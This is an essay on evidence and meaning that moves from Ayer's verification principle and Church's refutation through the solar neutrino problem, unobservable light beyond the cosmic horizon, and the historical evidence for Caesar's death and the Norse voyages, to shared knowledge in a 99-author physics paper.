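Ayer had to decide how closely a meaningful sentence must be connected to observation. If observations must be able to prove it, then "arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because nobody can test all arsenic. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) consider the alternatives. If observations must be able to refute the sentence, then "there is at least one red swan" is meaningless, because no number of white swans refutes it. If either proof or refutation is enough, both sentences count as meaningful, but "for every question, there is an answer" and claims about electrons still don't.

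Ayer therefore chose a weaker requirement. He counted a statement as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation statement that those premises do not imply alone. This closely resembles the idea of an empirical consequence, with the other premises as auxiliary assumptions. But as Isaiah Berlin noticed, Ayer put no limit on the other premises, so any sentence can pass the test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together imply "this is red", which the second sentence does not imply alone.

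In his 1946 second edition, Ayer restricted which premises could be used. He called a statement *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, combined with other observation statements, it implies an observation statement that they do not imply alone. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, combined with suitable premises, it implies something directly verifiable that the premises do not imply alone. Each of these premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

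The logician Alonzo Church replied in 1949 that this still admitted every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* gives his argument in symbols. It needs three logically independent observation statements, such as "the lamp is on" (p), "the bell is ringing" (q) and "the kettle is boiling" (r). If S is "the Absolute is lazy", the compound (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬S) means that either the lamp is off and the bell is ringing, or the kettle is boiling and the Absolute is not lazy.

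1. If the lamp is on, the first half of the compound is false, so the second half must be true and the kettle is boiling. The compound and one observation statement together imply a new one, which makes the compound directly verifiable.
2. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half is false, so the bell is ringing. "The Absolute is lazy" and a directly verifiable premise together imply an observation statement. This makes "the Absolute is lazy" indirectly verifiable, unless the compound implies on its own that the bell is ringing.
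3. If the compound does imply this on its own, then so does its second half, "the kettle is boiling and the Absolute is not lazy". The boiling kettle alone does not imply it, so "the Absolute is not lazy" is directly verifiable. A sentence has meaning if its denial does.

Church could have put any other sentence in place of S. The basic difficulty is that a useless sentence can share in the observable consequences of the sentences around it. Ayer still thought that meaning and evidence were closely connected, but he accepted that a reliable criterion would first need a satisfactory account of how evidence confirms a claim.

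### The missing neutrinos

The Sun shines because hydrogen in its core fuses into helium at about 15 million degrees. Fusion also produces *neutrinos*, particles that interact with matter so rarely that nearly all fly straight out of the Sun. As Chen and Xu explain in *Solar neutrinos* (2025), physicists predict the number of neutrinos using the standard solar model, which calculates conditions inside the Sun from its mass, age, brightness and composition. About 60 billion should cross each square centimetre at the Earth every second.

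In the 1960s Raymond Davis began looking for solar neutrinos with 615 tons of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake mine in South Dakota. Very occasionally, a neutrino turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, which Davis's team extracted and counted. The capture rate is measured in SNU, where one SNU is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. In 1968 the team reported at most 3 SNU. *The Solar Neutrino Problem* gives the theorists' prediction that year as 7.5 ± 3.3, so the disagreement became serious only later, as both figures grew more precise. According to *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments*, the final measurement was 2.56 SNU, with two uncertainties of 0.16, and the prediction was 7.6, give or take about 1.2. In Davis's tank, that meant about one new argon atom every two days, when nearly three were predicted.

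Physicists could not tell from the shortfall alone which assumption was false. Davis might have been losing argon, so his team made argon in the tank with a neutron source and checked that they could recover it. *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy* lists this among several tests. An error in the solar model was more likely. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect came from a rare reaction, and *Neutrino Astrophysics* (2012) notes that their number varies roughly as the 22nd power of the core's temperature. A core 5% cooler than the model's would produce 0.95²² of the predicted neutrinos, or 32%, which is almost exactly what Davis found. For a decade or more, most explanations involved an error in the model, and theorists tried adding strong magnetic fields, rapid rotation and an unusual composition to it.

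The vibrations of the Sun's surface provided a separate check on its temperature. The speed of sound in a gas varies as the square root of the temperature, so a 5% cooler core would slow sound by about 2.5%. The measured speeds agreed with the model to within about 1%. The remaining possibility was that physicists had misunderstood neutrinos. Neutrinos come in three types, electron, muon and tau, and the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, the one type that Davis's chlorine could detect. In the 1950s, Bruno Pontecorvo had proposed an early form of *neutrino oscillation*, in which neutrinos change type as they travel. Oscillation requires neutrinos to have mass, but in the standard theory of particles they had none.

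The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada could test this because neutrinos react with its heavy water in several ways. One reaction detects only electron neutrinos, and another detects all three types equally. In 2002 Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation*, reported these results for the high-energy neutrinos:

| | Millions per cm² per second |
|---|---|
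| Electron neutrinos | 1.76 |
| Muon and tau neutrinos (best fit to all the data) | 3.41 |
| All types, measured together | 5.09 |
| All types, predicted by the solar model | 5.05 |

The muon and tau figure was 5.3 standard deviations above zero. A third reaction allows a further check. It is about 0.15 times as sensitive to muon and tau neutrinos as to electron neutrinos, so it should have given 1.76 + 0.15 × (5.09 − 1.76), or 2.26. The team measured 2.39, with an uncertainty of about 0.27.

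It was partly luck that 5.09 and 5.05 were so close, since the prediction was uncertain by nearly a fifth and the measurement by about an eighth. Solar physicists still disagree about how much of the Sun consists of heavy elements, and Chen and Xu give predictions of 5.46 and 4.50 for the two main views. But these differences are too small to explain a shortfall of two-thirds.

The most convincing evidence comes from nuclear reactors, which emit antineutrinos. Experiments with these confirmed the pattern first seen in solar neutrinos, as *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (2025) recounts. JUNO is a detector in southern China, 52.5 km from two nuclear power plants. *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (Adam, Ahola and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,294 candidate events to measure a quantity called sin²θ₁₂ as 0.3036 ± 0.0064. In oscillation theory, this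 is roughly the fraction of high-energy solar neutrinos that should still be electron neutrinos when they arrive. The Sudbury figures give 1.76/5.09, or 0.35, with an uncertainty of about 0.05. Few people could repeat either measurement, and everyone else relies on the teams' reports. But a mistake about the Sun's temperature could not have affected a measurement of reactors in Guangdong, so the agreement between the two results adds evidence.

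### Light that can never return

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. If this continues, a beam of light sent today towards an empty part of the sky will cross a boundary called the cosmic event horizon in roughly 11 billion years. After that, no signal from the beam's position can ever reach the Earth. Nothing special should happen to the beam as it crosses, but nobody on Earth could check this.

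It is unclear whether a claim about this beam is meaningful under Ayer's principle. Someone in its path could see it, but physics prevents anyone on Earth from getting there or hearing about it. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, would have counted the claim as meaningful. *Logical Positivism* describes him as requiring only that verification be logically possible, and there is no contradiction in supposing that someone is there to look.

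The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks instead whether the claim is probable, and distinguishes the *implied invisible* from the *additional invisible*. The beam's survival is an implied invisible. People accept the laws of physics because they are the simplest laws that fit an enormous number of observations, and those laws imply that light keeps going until it meets something. Anyone who accepts them is therefore committed to the beam's survival. A monster that eats the beam would be an additional invisible, and so would a speck of dust that happens to block it. Yudkowsky would leave each of these at the probability it had before anyone considered the beam. The monster's probability is negligible, and the speck's depends on how much dust there is in space. The question could matter in practice if a ship full of colonists would cross the horizon before arriving, because whether to send it depends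 partly on whether they will go on living once they are out of contact.

Probability theory makes the distinction exact. Let T be a theory, E the evidence for it, I something that T implies and A an independent addition:

- P(I | E) ≥ P(T | E), because I is true whenever T is.
- P(T and A | E) = P(T | E) × P(A | T and E). If the evidence has no bearing on A once T is given, the last factor is simply P(A | T), the same as before the evidence came in.

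Suppose evidence raises a theory's probability from 10% to 99%, and the monster has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing whether or not the theory is true. The theory and the monster together become about ten times as probable, but the monster alone becomes no more probable. This also deals with the kind of sentence that defeated Ayer's criterion. Galle's discovery made "Neptune exists and the Absolute is lazy" more probable, but only because it made Neptune's existence more probable.

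### Choosing between stories that fit the same data

A sceptic can alter a law instead of adding to it, for example by proposing that light vanishes when it crosses the Earth's cosmic horizon and otherwise behaves normally. This rule and the accepted one will always predict the same observations on Earth. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore always 1, and any preference for one must rest on something other than observation.

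Scott Alexander, in *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science*, argues that scientists need simplicity to choose between explanations that no test can separate. His main example is the idea that Satan buried fake dinosaur fossils to deceive people. A competent Satan would put the bones exactly where palaeontologists expect them, so no fossil could separate the two explanations. The lack of a deciding test counts equally against both, and Alexander prefers palaeontology because it requires fewer strange things to be true. He makes the same point about the Sphinx. Archaeologists disagree about which of two pharaohs built it, and the evidence that would settle the question may be lost, but they can still reject a story about Atlantis that someone has carefully fitted to the known facts.

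Alexander admits that he has no rigorous definition of the simplicity he has in mind. Yudkowsky uses one from computer science, Solomonoff induction, which halves a theory's starting probability for each extra binary digit in the program needed to state it. The program's length depends on the laws, not on how many things obey them, so a universe with billions of galaxies need not be less probable than a universe with one. If the vanishing rule took 20 extra digits, it would start out about a million times less probable than the accepted law.

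But a program's length depends on the programming language. Mathematicians have proved that switching between general-purpose languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be much larger than 20 digits. In a sufficiently strange language, the vanishing rule would be the shorter one. People's intuitions about simplicity are not a safe substitute. In an experiment by Tania Lombrozo (2007), participants chose between one disease and a combination of two to explain a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until the experimenters told them that the combination was ten times as common.

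The objection is a good reason not to trust a figure like "a million times". It does less damage to the verdict about Satan, because anyone using that story to predict where the next fossil will be has to work out the answer from palaeontology first. The vanishing rule has a similar defect. Every place in the universe has its own horizon, and light that has crossed the Earth's may be passing someone else, so a law that destroyed that light would have to single out the Earth. A critic can fairly say that preferring laws without a favoured place is also a preference for simplicity, but physicists have at least tested this one, and they have found the same laws everywhere they have been able to test.

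### Van Fraassen's limit

Bas van Fraassen rejects simplicity as a guide to truth, and in *The Scientific Image* (1980) he called it "surely absurd" to think the world more likely to be simple than complicated. The book defends *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims only at *empirically adequate* theories, those whose implications about observable things are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this is a view about the aim of science. Van Fraassen does not think it irrational to believe a theory's claims about unobservable things, but he denies that the evidence obliges anyone to. Few philosophers have adopted his position, though Votsis (2025), in *Grounded Empiricism*, calls it the most influential recent form of empiricism.

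Van Fraassen calls something observable if people could perceive it without instruments. The Moon's far-side mountains qualify because a person standing near them would see them, but neutrinos do not. On his view, someone can fully accept the Sudbury results while believing only that detectors will keep giving such readings. By contrast, Dudley Shapere argued in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) that neutrinos let physicists observe the Sun's core directly because they travel from it undisturbed. His argument is weaker now that physicists know most high-energy solar neutrinos change type on the way.

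Van Fraassen's limit allows belief in light beyond the cosmic horizon, even though no one on Earth can ever detect it. A bright enough beam would be visible to someone in its path, and an empirically adequate theory must be right about everything observable, including what nobody ever observes. The limit does not allow belief in neutrinos, even though physicists have detected them thousands of times.

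Gideon Rosen made the related point that present evidence does not favour "this theory is right about everything observable" over "this theory is right about everything observed so far". Bradley Monton and van Fraassen answered that scientists would have no reason to produce new phenomena if science aimed only to be right about what people had already observed. This fairly describes laboratory work, but it gives no reason to believe anything about a region where nobody from Earth can ever do an experiment. Paul Churchland asked why size should matter more than distance, since it is only an accident that people can change their position and not their size. Van Fraassen replied that the line between observable and unobservable reflects the limits of human experience and marks no deeper difference in the world.

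Van Fraassen is right that no measurement could distinguish "neutrinos exist" from "everything observable is as if neutrinos existed". But physicists needed the theory of neutrinos to work out that a reactor experiment in China should match the data from the Sun, just as Satan needed palaeontology. Van Fraassen explains scientific success by saying that scientists discard theories that fail. This explains why the surviving theories fit old data, but not why one of them should also fit a new kind of experiment.

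Even without his limit, a tested theory does not support all its consequences equally, because the tests may bear on only part of it. The beam's survival follows from laws about how light travels, which experiments have tested very thoroughly. The claim that nobody on Earth could ever find out about the beam also depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate, which is much less certain. If the acceleration stopped, the beam would still exist, and news of it might one day reach the Earth. No law implied the mountains on the far side of the Moon, and the evidence for them came from the parts of the far side that astronomers could already see. Successful tests of the laws of physics do not support the existence of the monster or the lazy Absolute.

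## The Norse in America and the death of Caesar: events known only through records

Neutrinos from the Sun keep arriving, so physicists who doubt an old measurement can make a new one. Historians cannot observe a past event again. A group of senators killed Julius Caesar in Rome on 15 March 44 BC, and everything people now know about the killing comes from books, coins and other remains. Until 1960, people knew of the Norse voyages to North America almost entirely from medieval texts.

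Hume's *Of the component parts of our reasonings concerning cause and effect*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), uses Caesar's death to explain how people come to believe in a past event. The reader sees letters on a page and remembers what such letters mean. The writer either saw the murder or relied on someone else's account, and the chain of accounts leads back to the people in the room. Hume thought that each step was an inference from an effect to its cause, and that the chain had to start from something the reader sees or remembers, because otherwise each inference would depend on another and nothing would support the whole chain.

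### How much a chain of copies loses

In *Of the Degrees of Assent* (1689), John Locke warned that such chains grow weaker with length. He pointed out that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. He considered a man's report of what he knows himself good evidence, but thought it grew weaker each time someone else repeated it. Locke complained that many people did the opposite and respected an opinion more the longer others had been repeating it.

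Suppose each copyist has a 95% chance of passing on a particular claim unchanged, and nobody corrects mistakes. After 20 copies, the chance that the claim is intact is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig made a similar calculation about the Gospels and concluded that the evidence for them would run out by the year 3150.

But many ancient texts reached the present by more than one route. If ten separate lines of 20 copies lead from the original, the chance that at least one is intact is 1 − 0.64¹⁰, or about 99%. A reader still has to work out which one. Copyists who work separately seldom make the same mistake, so two lines that agree have probably both kept the original wording, and there is a 92% chance that at least two of the ten are intact. Editors use this principle when they compare manuscripts. If several share a distinctive mistake, the editors treat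 them as descendants of one faulty copy and count them once.

The result depends heavily on where the lines separate. Suppose only one manuscript survived the early Middle Ages, so that all ten lines share their first ten copies. The chance that at least one line preserves the claim intact drops to about 60%, because later copyists cannot repair a mistake that all their manuscripts inherited. As Locke wrote, "no probability can rise higher than its first original", so good copying cannot help if the first writer was wrong.

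Hume considered the problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, another section of the *Treatise*. He thought that belief was a kind of vividness, which passed from the page in front of the reader to the distant event and faded a little at each step. On this view, belief in Caesar should fade away as the chain of copies gets longer. Hume found this absurd, and answered that the steps are all of one kind. Printers and copyists produce each edition from an earlier one, so someone who understands one step understands them all, and the mind runs easily over the whole series.

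This explains why readers stay confident but does not justify their confidence. If each of 20 links carries the same 5% risk of corrupting a claim, the claim has only a 36% chance of surviving intact. Hume granted that if each link were merely probable, every history would eventually lose all its force. His answer works only if the links are nearly perfect. Printing comes close to this. If each edition has a 99.99% chance of preserving the claim, the chance that it survives 20 editions is 99.8%, and a publisher can always go back to an older copy.

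Hume gave a better argument elsewhere in the *Treatise*. He observed that the many people who affirm Caesar's existence could hardly all have conspired to deceive, and that anyone who tried would have risked public exposure (Faria, 2020, *David Hume, the Académie des inscriptions and the Nature of Historical Evidence*). This argument rests on the number of sources and their motives, and it applies to the original reports as well as to later copies. Cicero wrote about the murder in letters within weeks. About two years later, Brutus, one of the killers, issued coins showing two daggers and the words EID MAR, for the Ides of March. Some of these coins survive, so modern readers can examine them without relying on copyists.

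### Anscombe's objection

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Hume had misdescribed the belief in Caesar's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* sets out the objection she made in *Hume and Julius Caesar* (1973). People already believe that Caesar died at a meeting of the senate and infer from this that there must have been eyewitnesses, rather than first establishing that observant people were in the room and then concluding that he died there. Likewise, hardly any reader knows who the copyists were, and readers trust the chain of copies because they already accept the event.

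Anscombe is right about the order in which people come to believe these things, but that order does not settle which belief supports which. If historians discovered that nobody who described Caesar's murder had any connection with anyone present, readers would have to reconsider their belief in it, even if they had never thought about the witnesses. *On Certainty on the Foundations of History as a Discipline* (Hamilton, 2022) quotes a passage in which Anscombe herself describes belief in recorded history as belief that a chain of reports goes back to people who knew at the time. Hume's chain can therefore make the belief reasonable, even though almost nobody reaches the belief by reasoning through the chain.

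Anscombe also argued that some historical claims are beyond checking. A schoolchild who thinks Shakespeare invented Caesar can look him up and learn that he was real, but a historian has nothing more certain than Caesar's existence to check it against. Her teacher Ludwig Wittgenstein had once written that someone might find a document showing that Caesar never existed, which she called a rare piece of stupidity. If someone found an inscription in which the emperor Augustus confessed to making Caesar up, she argued, they would dismiss it because it conflicts with so much else. She thought that an expert on Caesar can say when he wrote his books but has no special expertise on whether he existed, whereas King Arthur's existence is a question for experts.

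Hamilton defends her by comparing such claims to the rules of a game. A historian can argue that the events in Petrograd in October 1917 were a coup rather than a revolution. But someone who denies that there was any uprising has to suppose an enormous conspiracy to forge documents and newsreels, and then has no firm facts left to argue from. Hamilton accepts that a claim's status can change. The claim that Napoleon existed did not have this rule-like status while he was an obscure young officer, and it might lose that status if a nuclear war destroyed most of what people know.

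Critics have accepted only part of this. Duran (2014), in *Anscombe and "Hume and Julius Caesar"*, thinks Anscombe may have found a mistake in Hume but did not complete her own argument. Catherine Elgin (2010), as summarised in PhilArchive's *Citations of Hume and Julius Caesar*, agrees that some historical claims are harder to dislodge than others but denies that any are invulnerable.

The arithmetic supports Elgin's view. Suppose the evidence puts the odds at a billion to one in favour of Caesar's having existed, and the inscription is a thousand times as probable if he never existed. After the find, the odds are still a million to one in his favour, so the finder is right to dismiss the inscription. But three such finds, if independent, would bring the odds down to even. Ordinary evidence could therefore in principle overturn the claim that Caesar existed, though it would take an extraordinary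 amount.

Anscombe argued that historians cannot answer a general doubt about their sources by testing each one against the rest. The other sources also come from people who believed what others had taught them, so a general reason for doubting one is a reason for doubting them all, which leaves nothing to test them with. In the 1690s the French Jesuit Jean Hardouin, an expert on ancient coins, came close to such a doubt. He decided that medieval monks had forged all of classical literature except a few works, such as Virgil's *Georgics*. If he was right, no copy of the forged books should be older than the monks. Two centuries later, excavators at Oxyrhynchus in Egypt found scraps of ancient books, including a piece of Livy's history of Rome several hundred years older than the supposed forgers.

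Even a doubt as sweeping as Hardouin's could therefore be tested. Anscombe's argument does succeed against someone who doubts everything, including whether scholars can date a papyrus or read Latin. No discovery could reassure such a person, but few people who question a historical claim doubt that much.

### How historians limit their dependence on witnesses

Some history lacks early witnesses. Faria recounts how Louis-Jean Levesque de Pouilly told the Académie des inscriptions in Paris in 1722 that the history of Rome's first four centuries was unreliable. He argued that later Roman historians had depended on priestly annals full of fables, and that few records survived from before the Gauls sacked the city in about 390 BC. His opponent Claude Sallier answered that the Romans had lost only some of their records, and that public documents could not have contained blatant falsehoods. Both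 were asking what the first writers could have known. By that standard, the evidence for Caesar is much stronger than the evidence for Rome's early kings.

In the nineteenth century the German historian Leopold von Ranke made the question a standard part of historical research. He told historians to rely as far as possible on *primary sources*, documents that people produced during the events they concern or soon afterwards, instead of taking the word of earlier historians. He searched the archives of Venice, Austria and other states, and especially valued confidential diplomatic reports. Using such sources shortens the chain of testimony. A historian who reads an ambassador's original letter does not depend on any copyist, but still depends on the ambassador, who may have been repeating gossip, and on the officials who decided which letters to keep.

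R. G. Collingwood, a British philosopher who also excavated Roman sites, wanted historians to be more independent than this. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he agreed with the historian J. B. Bury that history is a science, in the sense of an organised body of knowledge. He used "testimony" narrowly, for a ready-made answer that a historian accepts on someone else's authority, and he thought that merely collecting such answers is not yet doing history. In his view, a historian should start with a question and use a statement as evidence for answering it, even if whoever made it was talking about something else. His French contemporary Marc Bloch gave the memoirs of the duc de Saint-Simon as an example. Much of their news about the court of Louis XIV may be false, but they are good evidence of how a great nobleman there saw the world.

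C. A. J. Coady replied that historians still get many basic facts ready-made from people who were there. One of his examples was the three days of street fighting in Brussels in September 1830. Historians cannot observe the fighting, and bullet marks on a wall would hardly reveal how many days it lasted. Collingwood could have accepted the fact as a conclusion from several reports, since he objected to treating witnesses as authorities, not to using their statements as evidence. But a historian who tests one report against others has to rely on some of them, and nobody has time to recheck every date and catalogue entry that colleagues supply. Collingwood's method lets historians choose whom to rely on for each question, but it does not free them from relying on others.

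### The Norse in Newfoundland

The two main accounts of the Norse voyages are the *Saga of the Greenlanders* and the *Saga of Erik the Red*. Icelanders probably wrote them down in the thirteenth century, more than 200 years after the events, and the oldest surviving manuscripts are from the fourteenth. In both sagas, people from Greenland sail to a country they call Vinland, where grapes grow. They spend several winters in the new lands, trade and fight with the inhabitants, and eventually give up.

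The sagas disagree about much else. In the *Saga of the Greenlanders*, a trader called Bjarni Herjólfsson is the first to sight the new land, and Leif Eriksson later buys Bjarni's ship and sails there to explore. In the *Saga of Erik the Red*, Leif finds it by accident on his way home from Norway. His brother Thorvald dies of an arrow wound in both, but in the *Saga of Erik the Red* the archer is a one-legged creature.

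In about 1075, long before the sagas were written, the German cleric Adam of Bremen wrote that the king of Denmark had told him of an island called Vinland, where vines grew wild. Adam could not have taken this from the sagas, but he and the Icelanders might have depended on the same sailors' stories. Their agreement was therefore good evidence that people had long been telling such stories, and weaker evidence that the stories were true.

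The one-legged archer illustrates Collingwood's approach. European scholars placed one-legged people in Africa, and a medieval Icelandic text on geography reports that some people thought Vinland was connected to Africa. The archer is therefore fairly good evidence of what the saga's writer had been reading, though poor evidence of how Thorvald died.

If Norse people had spent winters in North America, they should have left the remains of houses. To look for them, archaeologists needed an auxiliary assumption about where Vinland was. Many searchers concluded from the grapes in the sagas that it was in or near New England, and found nothing convincing there. The Norwegian explorer Helge Ingstad thought the Norse had landed further north. In 1960 he asked in the fishing villages of northern Newfoundland about old ruins, and George Decker of L'Anse aux Meadows showed him some low, overgrown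 ridges. Ingstad's wife, the archaeologist Anne Stine Ingstad, led excavations there from 1961 to 1968. Her team uncovered eight turf buildings like those in Iceland and Greenland, along with a bronze cloak pin, a soapstone weight for spinning thread, iron nails and waste from smelting iron. The Indigenous peoples of the region did not smelt iron, so these finds would have been extremely unlikely if no Europeans had lived there.

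The finds did not show exactly when the Norse had been there. Archaeologists can date wood by its carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that a tree takes in from the air as each ring grows. Half of it decays in about 5,730 years, so only 1% decays in 83 years. A measurement error of 0.3% therefore shifts the date by about 25 years, and past changes in the atmosphere add more uncertainty. Earlier carbon-14 dates for the site spanned the whole Viking Age.

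Margot Kuitems, Michael Dee and colleagues found a way round this in *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in AD 1021* (2021). In 993 a burst of cosmic rays, probably from the Sun, raised the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by about 1% within a year. Trees all over the world took in the extra carbon-14. Scientists know the year because they found the jump in wood whose rings they can count back from the present without a gap. The team measured the carbon-14 in successive rings of three pieces of wood from L'Anse aux Meadows, each from a different tree. Someone had cut all three with metal blades, and each still had the last ring the tree grew, just under the bark. In every piece, the jump was in the 29th ring counting inwards from the bark. Each tree therefore added 28 more rings after 993 and stopped growing in 1021.

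A tree sometimes fails to grow a ring, but a missing ring in one piece would have given it a different date from the others. The Norse might also have cut up driftwood from trees that had died long before, but three such trees are unlikely to have died in the same year. Few laboratories could repeat the measurements. Anyone can visit the site and see the outlines of the buildings, though most visitors will need an archaeologist to explain what makes the outlines Norse.

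The site supports some of the sagas' claims much better than others:

| Saga claim | Evidence from L'Anse aux Meadows |
|---|---|
| Norse people reached land west of Greenland and wintered there | Strong: turf buildings, ironworking and wood cut with metal blades |
| They did so around the year 1000 | Good: trees cut in 1021, about two decades after the sagas' date for Leif's voyage |
| Women went with them | Some: the spinning weight, since spinning was usually women's work |
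| They found grapes | Indirect: butternuts, which did not grow in Newfoundland but did grow in New Brunswick, as wild grapes do |
| Bjarni or Leif was the first to see the coast | None |
| Thorvald died of an arrow wound | None |
| Leif's sister Freydis had some of her companions killed | None |

The woodcutters of 1021 may have belonged to an expedition described in the sagas or to one that no saga mentions. Their work also does not help us decide whether Thorvald died of an arrow wound or a fever, since it is equally probable either way.

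Evidence that the Norse reached America could indirectly support the story of Thorvald's death there, because the same storytellers passed on both claims. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the sagas are a good source, with 80% of their claims true, or a poor one, with 30% true. Each claim then has a 55% chance of being true. If excavators confirm one claim, the chance that the sagas are a good source rises to 73%, and the chance that another claim is true rises to 66%. The real effect on Thorvald's story should be smaller, because even careless storytellers can remember that their people once sailed to a distant country while forgetting who died there and how.

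### What a belief about the past leads one to expect

Before 1960, people who believed in the Norse voyages had reason to expect that somebody might find Norse houses in North America. Most beliefs about the past lead to less obvious expectations. Yudkowsky has argued that people should be able to say what experiences their beliefs lead them to expect, and should give up beliefs that lead them to expect none. In an online discussion, one reader objected that his belief in the Crusades would never affect anything he saw or heard. Another replied that reading a history book is an experience too, and that if the Crusades had never happened, fewer history books would describe them.

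The first reader answered that belief in ghosts would also pass the test, since people who believe in ghosts can expect to find books about them. This is a good objection to any rule that only asks whether a belief leads to some expectation. But others in the discussion pointed out that a good theory must also explain why such books would exist if there were no ghosts, which is easy to do. People enjoy ghost stories and misinterpret noises in the night, so the books are nearly as probable without ghosts as with them, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is much harder to explain why Latin, Greek and Arabic writers would all describe the same invasions, and why there are European-style castles in Syria, if the Crusades never happened.

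One participant also suggested that someone who suspects historians are wrong can check whether the documents they cite are forgeries. In 1965 Yale University published a map that showed Vinland and seemed to date from about 1440. In 2021 Yale researchers reported that its ink contained a titanium compound first used by manufacturers in the 1920s. The map had never been good evidence for the Norse voyages, and by then the case for them did not depend on it.

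The same belief can lead people with different skills to expect different things. A reader who believes in the Norse voyages expects to find them in an encyclopedia, a chemist expects the ink of a genuine medieval map to be free of modern pigments, and an archaeologist expects Norse buildings to contain Norse tools. The reader's expectation is the easiest to check but the least informative, because encyclopedias would describe the voyages even if the experts were wrong.

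Ayer once suggested that statements about the past are really rules for predicting experiences of this kind. But this confuses what a belief is about with the evidence for it. The belief that Thorvald died of an arrow wound is about a man in the eleventh century or a little earlier, not about what archaeologists will dig up. A skeleton with an arrowhead among its ribs would be some evidence for the story, although it would be hard to show that the skeleton was Thorvald's. If his bones have dissolved in the soil, there may be nothing left to find, but the story of his death would still be true or false.

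## A particle physics paper with 99 authors: who knows the result?

Physicists who write a paper together can question one another, but in a large team no member has seen all the evidence for the team's result. Hardwig ended his 1985 paper with such a case. In 1983 a team at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California reported how often high-energy light produces particles that contain a *charm quark*, one of the six types of quark. The report was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors.

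One of them, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, told Hardwig how the team had done the work. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent roughly 50 more person-years collecting data. They sent light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails. Five regional groups went through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. If the others worked at the same speed, the whole result took some 280 person-years, or seven working lives of 40 years.

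A lone physicist would also have lacked the skills. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the paper. A few people who had worked closely with the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about it.

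Hardwig called this an extreme example, but in 2015 the two largest teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors.

Hardwig reduced the arrangement to five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
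- E knows that D knows that p.

In a simplified version of the charm experiment, A might know from testing the camera that it shows details 55 micrometres across (m). C has never tested the camera but knows that if it is this sharp, certain short trails in the pictures must come from charmed particles (o). B knows how much light entered the chamber (n). D combines B's figure with C's to work out how often light produces charm (p), and E reads the answer in a journal. D did the final calculation but cannot vouch for either number in it.

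Hardwig thought it would be absurd to say that no one knows p, because so much of science works this way. He offered two conclusions and left readers to choose. The first is that D and E know p without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that only the group knows p, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspected that philosophers would find the second easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence.

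### Knowing without the evidence

Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, shows that part of the first conclusion, which sounds paradoxical, follows from two widely accepted principles. Nobody can know something false, and people know what they correctly infer from other things they know. If E knows that D knows p, E can infer that p is true. It is harder to explain how E could know that D knows p. Kappel thinks that members of large teams often cannot establish this about one another. D did not watch A test the camera, and might not have recognised a bad test.

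Some philosophers think Hardwig underestimated how much evidence D has. Miller and Freiman recount in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman argued that people usually have plenty of indirect evidence, such as matching reports from several colleagues, signs of who is honest and competent, and experts' records of successful predictions. For example, D may know that A's previous cameras worked well.

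Boaz Miller replied that scientists quite often announce discoveries based on defective evidence, and that these announcements look the same to their colleagues as sound ones. As with Fred and Wilma, whether D gains knowledge then depends on whether A's evidence is sound, though D may be equally justified in believing A in both cases.

Kappel himself proposes that D can know something on trust if A is trustworthy and D's trust is both discriminating, so that D tends to trust the right people, and sensitive to signs that something is wrong. D does not need evidence that A is trustworthy, just as people can learn from their eyesight without first proving that it works. The proposal depends on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Many philosophers reject this view, partly because it lets people be more confident than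 their own evidence warrants. But it suggests that a team's result can be strong because of how the laboratory works. If the laboratory's hiring, testing and reviewing keep bad cameras out, D need not be good at spotting them.

Small risks also add up in a large team. If a result depends on 50 contributions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. D could have excellent reasons to believe each colleague and still have rather weak reasons to believe the result. Hardwig's formula that good reasons pass from one person to the next is therefore safe for short chains, but for long ones only if somebody also checks the result as a whole.

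### Can a group know something that no member knows?

Hardwig's second conclusion needs an account of which group knows the result. If the group is the 99 authors, then E, who only read the paper, does not know the result, and neither does any other physicist. Hardwig counted E as part of the group, but then the group grows whenever somebody reads the paper.

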